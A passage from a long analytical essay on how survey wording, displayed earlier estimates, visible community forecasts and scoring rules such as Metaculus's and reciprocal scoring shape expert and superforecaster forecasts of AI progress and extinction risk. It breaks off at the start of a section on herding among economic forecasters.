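The panel repeated one question from 2025, about AI's impact by 2040. On its scale, a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, scores 7, a "technology of the century", such as electricity, scores 8, and the rise of humans scores 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

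Deference between the groups can't explain all of this movement. If each group had moved toward the other's 2025 average, the experts' average would have fallen. It rose, and the superforecasters finished slightly above where the experts had begun. A more natural explanation is that both groups responded to something else, such as nine months of progress in AI. The public's average rose by only 0.07, which is slight evidence that the other two groups weren't just following the news.

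Still, the panelists worked from some of the same information. They answer alone, because Murphy and colleagues dropped the XPT's teams after debate had generally failed to resolve disagreements. But they all see the same background and historical figures with each question, and Murphy and colleagues warn that this makes the forecasts less independent. In one case the panelists saw an estimate that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in the United States. That figure came from an early version of a paper whose later version implied about 4%, so panelists who started from 2% shared the same error. The institute also published the panel's first results in November 2025. Panelists could look up those forecasts before answering again in the spring, though it is unclear how many did.

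New evidence may therefore explain much of the rise on the impact scale, but it can't explain why the dates 2050 and 2047 are so close. The two groups already agreed on most questions in 2025, and people who read the same background material and follow the same AI news might well have reached similar dates without learning from each other.

### Why people moved so little

Some of the stubbornness in the two earlier projects may have been sensible, if forecasters had good reason to think they knew more than their opponents. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT who was worried about AI, wrote that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, and that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). The experts could reply that superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next year or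 two, mostly in politics and economics.

But weights as low as those of 2023 require an extreme view of the other side. When two forecasters' errors are independent, the best weight to give the other's estimate is

best weight = own error variance / (own error variance + other's error variance)

A weight of 0.05 is right only if the other person's error variance is 19 times one's own, which makes their typical error more than four times as large. The sceptics' weight of 0.03 requires a typical error more than five times as large. The two groups can't both be right that the other is so much less accurate, and the XPT questions that have since resolved don't support such a wide difference in skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on 38 of them,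 and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

The calculation assumes, however, that neither group had taken the other's views into account in its first forecast. That is doubtful, because the argument about AI risk was public long before 2023. A sceptic might have estimated 0.01% from the arguments alone, then raised her estimate to 0.10% out of respect for the people who were worried. She would have no reason to raise it again when she met eleven of them, unless they told her something new. Her first forecast would already have been an all-things-considered view, in the earlier terms, and the low weight she then put on advice would not include her earlier deference.

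Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% before he read the XPT results, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% afterwards. He moved 27% to 43% of the distance to the AI experts' 3% in percentage points, or 14% to 24% in log-odds. The percentage-point range includes the laboratory average of 39%. He gave McCluskey's account as his strongest reason for not going further. He was tempted to defer to unnamed experts, but less so once he had heard their arguments and found them weak.

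Lack of effort is a good explanation for part of the XPT result. One participant who commented on the institute's announcement had lost motivation because everything took longer than expected. One forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes, and teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate for the discussion and had wanted to set up calls. Yet another recalled that only about a third of the group joined the discussion.

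Some of the answers also look careless. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The AI experts' medians were 15% and 5%. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so some people in each group must have contradicted themselves, and small shifts in such forecasts don't mean much in either direction.

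However, the 2023 collaboration largely removed this problem. Its participants put in dozens of hours and could summarize the other side's arguments well, but they still hardly changed their forecasts. More effort might have made the XPT forecasts more coherent, but it probably wouldn't have led the groups to agree.

Karger and colleagues favour a third explanation, that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it surpasses humans would make the same pattern of forecasts without any bias. They also observe that the worried participants overestimated how high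 other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be, which is harder to explain without bias. These participants seem to have believed that their view was more widely shared than it was.

Commitment to a side may also have made forecasters less willing to change their forecasts. One XPT participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups more stubborn. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook on danger influenced their forecasts along with evidence about AI. The institute chose the 22 people in the 2023 project because they disagreed strongly, and people with firm, opposing views are probably harder to persuade than the average forecaster.

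Yet superforecasters' views of AI do seem to change. In a survey run after the XPT, from November 2022 to February 2023, they gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. By 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it around 2047. The definitions of AGI differ, and the earlier one may have been more demanding because it covered human labour in general. The two groups of superforecasters were also not the same people. But the difference is so large that some of it is probably a real change of mind, much bigger than the change after four months of argument with experts.

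## Example figures and earlier estimates inside survey questions

Numbers in a survey question can influence forecasters even if they never see other respondents' answers. Survey designers sometimes add example probabilities to help people think about rare events, or list earlier estimates to save them research. Even a question with neither has to ask for a particular kind of answer, such as a percentage or a year. If these details affect the answers, people who fill in the same questionnaire may agree partly because of how its designers wrote it.

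### The public's 5% and 1 in 15 million

As a comparison for the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the same risks as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything by asking the specialists.

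The institute then gave the same people a different version of the question. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

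The first figure had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million to about 530. The higher estimate would justify enormous spending on prevention and the lower one very little.

The evidence about extinction had hardly changed between the two surveys, so at least one of the medians doesn't accurately reflect what the respondents believed. But we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format and how much from the examples, because the institute changed both at once. The respondents were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answer had been too high.

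Karger says that in a later survey the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. These respondents seem to have used the list as a ranking and to have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything on it. Someone who answers this way will say 1 in 10 million or 1 in 300,000 depending on which is the lowest probability listed. This shows that examples affect some people's answers, but Karger did not say how far the median moved, so we can't tell how much of the original drop they explain.

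Asking for a percentage may also affect the answers. People rarely use percentages below 1% in everyday life, so someone who thinks extinction is barely possible may write 1% as the lowest number that comes to mind. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, which fits this explanation. But the median in that survey was about 15%, far above the 2% that the institute's respondents gave, so other things evidently influence the answers too.

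The "1 in X" format has a different weakness. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against asking readers to compare such figures when the second number varies, because some people think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500. The institute's second version required this kind of comparison. A worried respondent who made this mistake could have written a very large X to express a very large risk, which would have lowered the median risk estimate.

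A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a way to test whether the example events or the "1 in X" answer format explained the tiny probabilities. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing fairly common events, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, the cause would be the examples. If only the second group did, it would be the format.

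Karger suspects that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If Karger is right, the public may have meant "very unlikely" by both 5% and 1 in 15 million.

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the example probabilities to affect experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could change the results greatly. A hundredfold drop, for instance, would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.03%. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the example probabilities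 on either group.

### The seven estimates in the tournament's background material

The background material on AI risk given to XPT participants included earlier forecasts and survey results, which one critic of the tournament lists as 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. The critic doubts that the experts' median ended up near these figures by coincidence. He or she suspects that the experts were unconsciously afraid to stray far from the figures, and that superforecasters were better at resisting their influence.

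A participant who had put the risk at 22% suspected that the list worked as a ceiling. The list included Ord's 10%, and the background material also mentioned Carlsmith's estimate. The participant thought many people took these two figures as the alarmist position and didn't want to sound even more alarmed.

Some participants openly relied on the published estimates. Karger, who followed the discussions, recalls that some experts said they were basing their forecasts on Ord's book, and that superforecasters replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence at all. Another participant, going from memory, thought about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Such open deference differs from the unconscious pull the critic describes, but it leads to the same double counting.

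One reply to the critic is that the earlier surveys had questioned people similar to the XPT's experts, who would give similar answers. About 42% of those experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the XPT's superforecasters, and the critic says that most of the listed estimates also came from effective altruism. AI Impacts' surveys offer some support for this reply. In both 2022 and 2023, machine-learning researchers gave a median of 5% for extinction or a comparably bad outcome. They had not been shown the XPT's list, although some may have seen other published estimates.

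Another reply is that participants' first and final forecasts barely differed, but this isn't quite true for AI extinction. According to Karger, the AI experts' median fell from 6% in the private first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts moved 55% of the way toward the superforecasters' first median in percentage points, or 28% in log-odds. That is much further than we would expect from the general finding that few participants changed their minds. Karger puts little weight on this shift because news about AI safety might explain it and the forecasts were not independent of one another. Many experts also dropped out before the end.

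Unchanged forecasts would not have been evidence against anchoring. If participants had the list beside the question when they made their first forecast, it could have influenced that forecast as much as the last one. The first forecasts (6%) support the critic's case better than the final ones (3%), because they are closer to the 5% that appears four times on the list.

The superforecasters' forecasts are a better argument against the critic. The superforecasters had the same background material, and their first median was 0.5%, a tenth of the list's most common figure, 5%. If we treat that median as one person's forecast and measure movement in percentage points, she gave the 5% figure a weight of at most 0.10, because starting at zero and moving a tenth of the way to 5% gives 0.5%.

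But measured in log-odds, the list could have influenced superforecasters a great deal. If a superforecaster would have answered 0.11% on her own and gave the listed 5% a weight of 0.39, the laboratory average, she would answer 0.5%, more than four times her own estimate. An expert who gave it the same weight would move only from 6.7% to 6%. On these assumptions, the list would have distorted the superforecasters' median much more than the experts', the opposite of what the critic suggests. A forecaster who gave a low answer did not copy the list, but she might have answered even lower without it.

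The spread of individual answers is evidence against a strong effect on either group. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. If the list had strongly influenced the answers, far more of them should have been close to 5%.

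Participants also had good reason to adjust some of the listed numbers. Ord's 1 in 10 is the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, including one in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. The XPT asked about extinction, so a forecaster who trusted Ord completely should have given a lower figure than his. Some may have done so, and even an answer well below 10% could therefore have been strongly influenced by his estimate.

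### A year or a probability

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI gets different answers depending on how it asks a question, even without listing earlier estimates. It asks in two ways about "high-level machine intelligence", which means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities framing, the survey names a probability, such as 50%, and the researcher gives the year by which such AI is that likely to exist. In the fixed-years framing, the survey names a year and the researcher gives the probability.

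A person with consistent beliefs would give equivalent answers whether asked for a year or a probability. If she thinks there is a 50% chance by 2045, she should say 50% when asked about 2045. But researchers asked for a year give earlier dates, on average, than those asked for a probability. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, participants received randomized subsets of the questions, so a difference between the two groups is much better evidence of a wording effect than the public's two answers about extinction, which came from the same people at different times.

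One possible explanation is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 50% presupposes that it will. A researcher who doubts this still has to give a date, and may just choose a distant one. If the survey instead specifies the years, she can express her doubt by giving each a low probability.

The survey's headline date combines both kinds of answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve through each person's three points and combines the curves. The analyst can then read off a probability for any year or a year for any probability, whichever version of the question the researcher answered.

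The curves make the two kinds of answer comparable, but they don't remove the effect of the wording. They can also produce dates that nobody gave. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an event at 5% within ten years, 15% within twenty and 35% within fifty. She hasn't said when the chance reaches 50%. A curve that keeps rising steadily after her last point might get there in a few more decades, while one that flattens out might take another century, and we can't tell from her answers which is right.

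The survey varies the subject of the question as well. It asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every *occupation*. The dates for a 50% chance are very different:

| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
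| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the latest edition's results and the forecast date for all tasks from the first edition in 2016, which was 2061.

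If anything, the date for all occupations should come before the date for all tasks, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to take over every occupation. According to Portfolio, the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and wording may contribute. The gap has shrunk by almost half since 2022, to 56 years, but that is still more than three times the 17 years by which the date for all tasks moved earlier over the same period.

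Adamczewski deals with this by combining the answers about tasks and occupations. In his analysis of the 2023 data, the median expert gives a 20% chance that either tasks or occupations will be feasible to automate completely by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. He recommends reporting two such points instead of the single year with a 50% chance. He also shows how much the experts disagree. The middle half gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103.

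This summary is less misleading than a single date, but it still depends on the questionnaire. If AI Impacts had asked more people about occupations and fewer about tasks, the combined dates would have been later even if no researcher had changed their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known limitations of expert surveys.

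The choice of headline affects people who never took the survey. A forecaster who reads that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 and moves her forecast toward that date is relying on their answers to the question about tasks. If the headline had used the same researchers' answers about occupations, she would have moved her forecast toward 2098.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. The 2024 survey had three versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three together, so the changes in wording probably had little effect on average.

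However, the median answer to the general version doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. People tend to give round percentages, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across the three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. A reader who sees only the two medians could easily think that the typical researcher had become twice as worried.

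### Testing the list on experts

Settling the dispute about the XPT's list requires an experiment that randomly assigns experts to see or not see earlier estimates. Both groups would get the same question, definitions and background reading, but only one would get the list. Experts would answer alone, and any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce would be the list's effect. A third group could see only the lowest published estimates, to test whether a different selection shifts answers in a different direction.

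A difference would show how much the numbers the organizers chose to display affected a survey's median, though it would not by itself prove bias. Readers need to know the size of that effect before treating the survey as new evidence.

The XPT had too few AI experts for a test like this. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / shift to detect)²

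Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that it makes sense to measure them by their base-10 logarithm. On that scale, a list that doubles people's estimates shifts them by about 0.3. If the standard deviation is 1, meaning that answers typically differ from the average by a factor of ten, the test would need roughly 180 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual level of statistical significance. By comparison, 29 AI experts answered the XPT's question. AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers in its latest survey and already gives different questions to different people at random, so it could show the list to a few hundred of them at little extra cost.

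Forecasting researchers already run controlled comparisons of question formats on more ordinary subjects. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online and had them answer some of the same questions twice, in different surveys. In one format, participants gave the probability of a given outcome, and in the other they gave the value corresponding to a given probability, much like the two framings in the AI survey.

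Experiments can also show which format gives more accurate answers when the true probabilities are known. Karger suggests asking people how likely someone in the United States is to die from a bee sting or a lightning strike, and checking the answers against mortality statistics. In September 2024 he described an experiment on low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. A format that helps people estimate deaths from bee stings may also be less useful for extinction, where there are no mortality statistics and people have to rely mainly on arguments.

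## Visible community forecasts and scoring rules that reward agreement

Unlike a survey, whose designers decide once which earlier estimates to show, a forecasting site such as Metaculus shows users a community estimate that updates as they answer, and scores them on accuracy. Users therefore have two reasons to move toward the community estimate: it may contain information they lack, and agreeing with it may improve their score.

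### How Metaculus computes the community prediction

The Metaculus community prediction is a median weighted toward recent forecasts, with half the total weight above it and half below. Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. In the published formula, forecast number n has a weight proportional to e^√n.

With these weights, on a question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 8,100 times as much as the oldest, and the newest 12 together carry half the total weight. This lets the community prediction respond quickly when many people change their minds.

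Metaculus initially hides the community prediction, for two or three days by default and for weeks on some tournament questions. After that, everyone sees it unless they hide it in their settings.

This hidden period does little to make the later community prediction independent. If 10 of the 100 forecasters answered during the hidden period and never updated, they would carry about 0.03% of the weight, and even 50 would carry less than 4%. Many would not count at all, because the site by default withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user confirms it. The community prediction on a long-running question about AGI therefore comes almost entirely from people who could see an earlier version of it.

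### What a copier earns

Until November 2023, Metaculus ranked its users mainly by points. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula, which had two parts. One compared the user's forecast with a forecast of 50%, and the other simulated a bet against every other forecaster. Both grew with the number of forecasters.

Copying the crowd's forecast scored well under this system. If 90 people had forecast a question, the crowd said 90% and events of this kind happened 90% of the time, a copier could expect about 40 points from the first part alone. The copier would also gain points from the bets, on average, because anyone who said 60% was in effect offering the copier favourable odds. The points ranking also favoured copiers because it rewarded answering many questions, and copying takes only seconds.

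Metaculus replaced the points with a Baseline score and a Peer score. It also had a Relative score, used in tournaments. In this table, p is the probability the user gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Score | Formula for a yes-or-no question | What a copier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 × (log₂ p + 1) | Usually a gain, if the crowd is well calibrated |
| Peer | 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the other users) | Usually a gain |
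| Relative | log₂ p − log₂ of the other users' median | Exactly zero |

The Baseline score compares a forecast with 50%, as the first part of the old points did. Someone who copies a well-calibrated forecast can expect a score of 53 if the forecast is 90% and 12 if it is 70%. Metaculus explains that the Baseline ranking adds up a user's scores over many questions. The copier's total therefore keeps growing. When a user objected to this, a Metaculus employee agreed that constant copying would produce a high Baseline ranking, but said that the hidden periods reduced the problem somewhat and that the site was monitoring it.

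The Peer score compares a user with the other forecasters, but copying the median still earns points because the median is usually better than the typical forecast that goes into it. Suppose three people say 90%, 70% and 40%, and a fourth copies the median of 70%. The copier gets about 10 points if the event happens and about 14 if it doesn't. The people at 90% and 40% each do badly in one of the two cases, which lowers the average score the copier is compared with.

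Only the Relative score gave zero points for copying the community forecast, but a copier could still win money. Older tournaments paid prizes in proportion to e^score multiplied by *coverage*, the share of the question's lifetime for which the user had a forecast. Since e^0 = 1, a copier with full coverage still got a share of the prize. According to Metaculus, most forecasters had negative Relative scores, so the copier would have earned more than most people who had forecast for just as long.

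Metaculus could counter this by giving the hidden period more weight when it calculates coverage. If that period counted for half of the total, someone who waited for the crowd's number could get at most 50% coverage, and if it counted for all of it, they would get none.

Metaculus moved away from the Relative score partly because users found the negative numbers demoralizing. It says its tournaments have used Peer scores since March 2024 and divide the prize money in proportion to the square of each user's total. A copier with a total of 200 could therefore still win money, but only a ninth as much as a forecaster whose research led to a total of 600.

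### Why the crowd matters even when copying pays nothing

An explanation of the old scoring system by Metaculus describes a simple way to remove the reward for copying, which is to subtract the crowd's log score from the user's:

net score = ln(user's probability for what happened) − ln(crowd's probability for what happened)

A user who enters the crowd's number always gets exactly zero. Now suppose the crowd says 70% and a forecaster rightly believes 80%. If the event happens, she gets ln(0.80/0.70), or about 0.134. If it doesn't, she gets ln(0.20/0.30), or about −0.405. Her expected score is

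0.80 × 0.134 − 0.20 × 0.405 ≈ 0.026

The unit is the *nat*, which is standard for natural logarithms. Her advantage is small compared with the luck on any one question. She would need about 280 separate questions like this before her average gain was twice its standard error, so a short record can't show whether someone who disagrees with the crowd knows more than the crowd does.

The calculation also assumes that 80% is right. Suppose instead that 80% is her independent impression and she thinks the crowd's 70% is just as well informed. Her best estimate is then 75%. Entering 80% would lose her about 0.001 nats on average, while entering 75% would gain her about 0.006. Subtracting the crowd's score takes the same amount off every possible answer, so it can't change which answer is best. The rule no longer rewards people who only copy the crowd, but it still rewards those with something to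 add for taking the crowd into account.

Pablo Stafforini, who forecasts on Metaculus, has defended this kind of deference against the worry that a site full of deferring users would resemble a stock market in which everyone buys index funds and nobody studies companies. He argued that the problem would correct itself, because people defer only while they expect the crowd to be more accurate than they are. If too much copying made the crowd worse, they would go back to using their own judgement.

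Stafforini also thinks that a good forecaster should know when other people are more reliable, and that a site can measure this skill only if it lets users defer. If a site's operators want less deference, he says, they should change the scoring rather than ask users to restrain themselves. He suggested adding a second ranking that subtracts the crowd's score. The existing ranking would then measure people's all-things-considered views, and the new one would measure their independent impressions.

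His argument about self-correction is convincing for questions that resolve every few weeks, because users can see when the crowd's accuracy declines. It is much weaker for forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, because the crowd could become less reliable for decades without any score showing it.

The second ranking would not quite measure independent impressions either, because a user who can see the crowd's number would still do best by using it, as the 75% example shows. It would work better to rank users only on their last forecast before the hidden period ended, an idea from Metaculus. They could still have seen an estimate somewhere else, but not the crowd's answer to that question.

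### Looking for herding in Metaculus data

The old points gave users an obvious reason to copy the existing median, and one volunteer researcher checked whether they had. He collected 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that had lasted less than a year and looked at the first quarter of each question's lifetime. If later users mostly repeated the median, adding their forecasts should not make it more accurate, and the range containing the middle half of the forecasts should narrow steadily.

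The median became more accurate, at least at first. On 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, its average Brier score improved from 0.236 with 2 forecasters to 0.197 with 8 and 0.179 with 32. Some of this improvement may have come from news that arrived while the later users were joining. The comparison between questions was less clear, since each doubling in the number of forecasters went with an improvement of 0.012, but the 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.026 to a deterioration of 0.002. Popular questions may also have been easier, since a commenter found that they more often had a probability close to 0% or 100%.

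The spread of the middle half of the forecasts stayed at 21 or 22 percentage points as the number of forecasters rose from 4 to 32. The researcher concluded that there was little evidence of herding, or at least that herding did not increase as more people joined.

The second conclusion is safer. If one user in five copied the median from the start, the range would be too narrow, but it would not shrink as the crowd grew. The same would be true if every user moved 39% of the way toward the median, the average shift in advice experiments. The researcher would have needed to know how widely forecasts varied when users could not see the median to detect either pattern.

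A footnote contains better evidence against herding. The researcher found that when the median moved in one direction, its next move was no more likely to be in the same direction. If new users shaded their forecasts toward an outdated median, the median would take several steps to reach the value their information supported, and those steps would tend to go in the same direction. Independent forecasts would not produce this pattern. But the researcher did not say how large a correlation had to be for the data to reveal it, so moderate herding remains possible.

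The commenter did find one sign of copying. Users like to enter multiples of five, and many medians are multiples of five, so some exact matches are inevitable. But users also favoured the median when it was not a multiple of five. Some may have agreed with the median after doing their own research, but many people are unlikely to arrive independently at a number like 63%.

A Metaculus employee later recomputed the community prediction without each user in turn. A user's forecast was helpful if removing it made the crowd's score worse. More than 90% of contributions changed the crowd's Brier score by no more than 2%. The average contribution was slightly helpful even though the average user was slightly harmful, apparently because the most frequent forecasters contributed most of the improvement.

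Even forecasts that exactly copied the current median sometimes changed the crowd's score by more than 10%, which the employee attributed to copies making the median slower to move. For example, if five people forecast 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the median is 60%. If news then leads the lowest two to switch to 90%, the median rises to 80%. But if three more people had copied the 60% and did not react to the news, the median would rise only to 65%.

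The employee also noticed that users seemed to forecast closer to the crowd as they gained experience. This could be herding, but experienced users may also have learned to make better forecasts or how often the crowd is right. The employee judged the trend by eye from a chart, without a statistical test.

Removing a user from the calculation can show how that person's forecast directly affected the median, but not how it affected other people's forecasts. Suppose an early user enters 90%, the community prediction rises, and twenty others see it and raise their forecasts. Deleting the early user leaves those twenty higher forecasts in place, so the measured influence would be almost zero. Neither analysis could measure this indirect influence, which matters most for a deference cascade.

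### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

Metaculus can score its users because most of its questions eventually resolve. For questions that won't resolve for decades, the XPT's organizers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of another group of participants. The organizers can pay forecasters as soon as both groups have answered.

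The method relies on both groups looking for the truth. If a forecaster can't talk to the other group and expects its members to study the question seriously, her own best estimate may also be her best guess at their median. She then has a financial reason to research carefully.

However, both groups may find another number more easily. Suppose a well-known survey puts a risk at 5%, while a forecaster's own research points to 15%. She trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 10%. But she has to predict the other group's answer. She expects its members' research to point to 10% on average. If they also give the survey half the weight, they will answer 7.5%, so she should give that answer too.

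If she expects the other group to reason the same way, she should go down to 6.25%. Each further round of reasoning halves the remaining distance to 5%, and forecasters who kept going indefinitely would simply repeat the survey. Most people would presumably stop after a step or two, but every step gives more weight to the published number and less to private research. Without a published number, they could converge only on their estimates of the truth.

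This supports the common objection that reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what most people already believe. A forecaster with an excellent but unpopular argument for 20% scores best by entering the 3% she expects everyone else to enter. Reciprocal scoring would also penalize the worried XPT participants for overestimating other people's forecasts, even if they were right about AI.

Researchers can validate reciprocal scoring on questions that resolve soon, by paying some forecasters for accuracy and others for predicting another group's median. If both are equally accurate, paying forecasters to predict the median evidently motivates useful research. But this would be weaker evidence that the method works for questions about extinction. On short-run questions, forecasters learn from regular outcomes which sources to trust, and they can expect the other group to have learned the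 same. On extinction, both groups may share an error that no outcome has exposed, and reciprocal scoring would pay them for sharing it.

### The panel's scenario question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a related method in its first survey. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panelists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

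Asking people to predict how the panelists will vote in 2030 has an advantage over asking one group to predict another's forecast. The panelists will vote after seeing what AI can do, so knowing today's received opinion helps less. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the panel's report, said that the format made it possible to reward good answers. He cited work by Witkowski and colleagues (2017) and Karger and colleagues (2021), whose methods he said also relied on the wisdom of crowds.

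The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow, 2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning.

On the panel's question too, the share of panelists expected to choose an answer can differ greatly from the chance that the answer wins the vote. One forecaster might be sure that 2030 will be hard to classify, with 23% of panelists choosing rapid progress and most of the others choosing moderate. Another might see a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that every panelist chooses rapid progress, and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both forecasters' expected share for rapid progress is 23%, but the first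 gives it almost no chance of winning the vote, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

The second forecaster thinks the share will be either 0% or 100%, with 0% much more likely, so she could reasonably answer 0% instead of 23%. The survey's average may therefore combine answers from people who interpreted the question differently. The 23% can represent, at most, the chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose rapid progress.

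Yarrow's original complaint, made on 14 November 2025, was about the slow scenario, which described the least progress of the options. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Yarrow considered this close to AGI and worried that presenting it as the minimum would raise people's expectations. To show that the bar was high, Yarrow pointed out that Metaculus users did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although their question had some requirements that the panel's scenario lacked.

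Murphy replied that some panelists had thought the opposite, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. He also noted that the question asked for the *best* match, so anyone who expected AI to stagnate could still choose slow progress. That makes the question answerable, but the 28% then combines people who expected the slow scenario with people who expected almost no progress.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued from the panelists' answers that a large effect was unlikely. If panelists had thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious as a minimum, they should have expected more than 28% to choose it. Yarrow answered that one version of a question can't show how its wording affected people. He is right that the effect can't be measured this way. Researchers found the large gap between "tasks" and "occupations" in AI Impacts' surveys only because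 they had asked about both. But Tereick's point is still evidence against the stronger claim that most panelists saw the slow scenario as nearly AGI. The institute could settle this by giving a random half of the panel a slow scenario in which AI barely improves.

The institute accepted the criticism of how it had reported the result. Murphy first agreed to add the words "best matching". After further objections from Yarrow and a blogger called titotal, the institute also stopped calling the figures probabilities. By 2 December, its report and public announcement said the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. It did not change the slow scenario, which panelists had already answered questions about.

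The mistake had already affected an argument about deference. Yarrow had looked at the report because an employee of the institute said its 23% figure should change Yarrow's view of how soon AGI might arrive. The employee had answered the survey as a forecaster but had not helped design it. The employee later admitted misunderstanding the question and largely withdrew the advice, but maintained that the survey was still some evidence that Yarrow's view was far from the experts'.

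## Herding among economic forecasters, stock analysts and pollsters

Stock analysts learn within a year or so how accurate their earnings forecasts were, and economists and pollsters also see regular results. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of these forecasts with outcomes, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Researchers still disagree about how common herding is, mainly because forecasters who have the same information can make similar forecasts without copying one another.

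### Comparing disagreement with error

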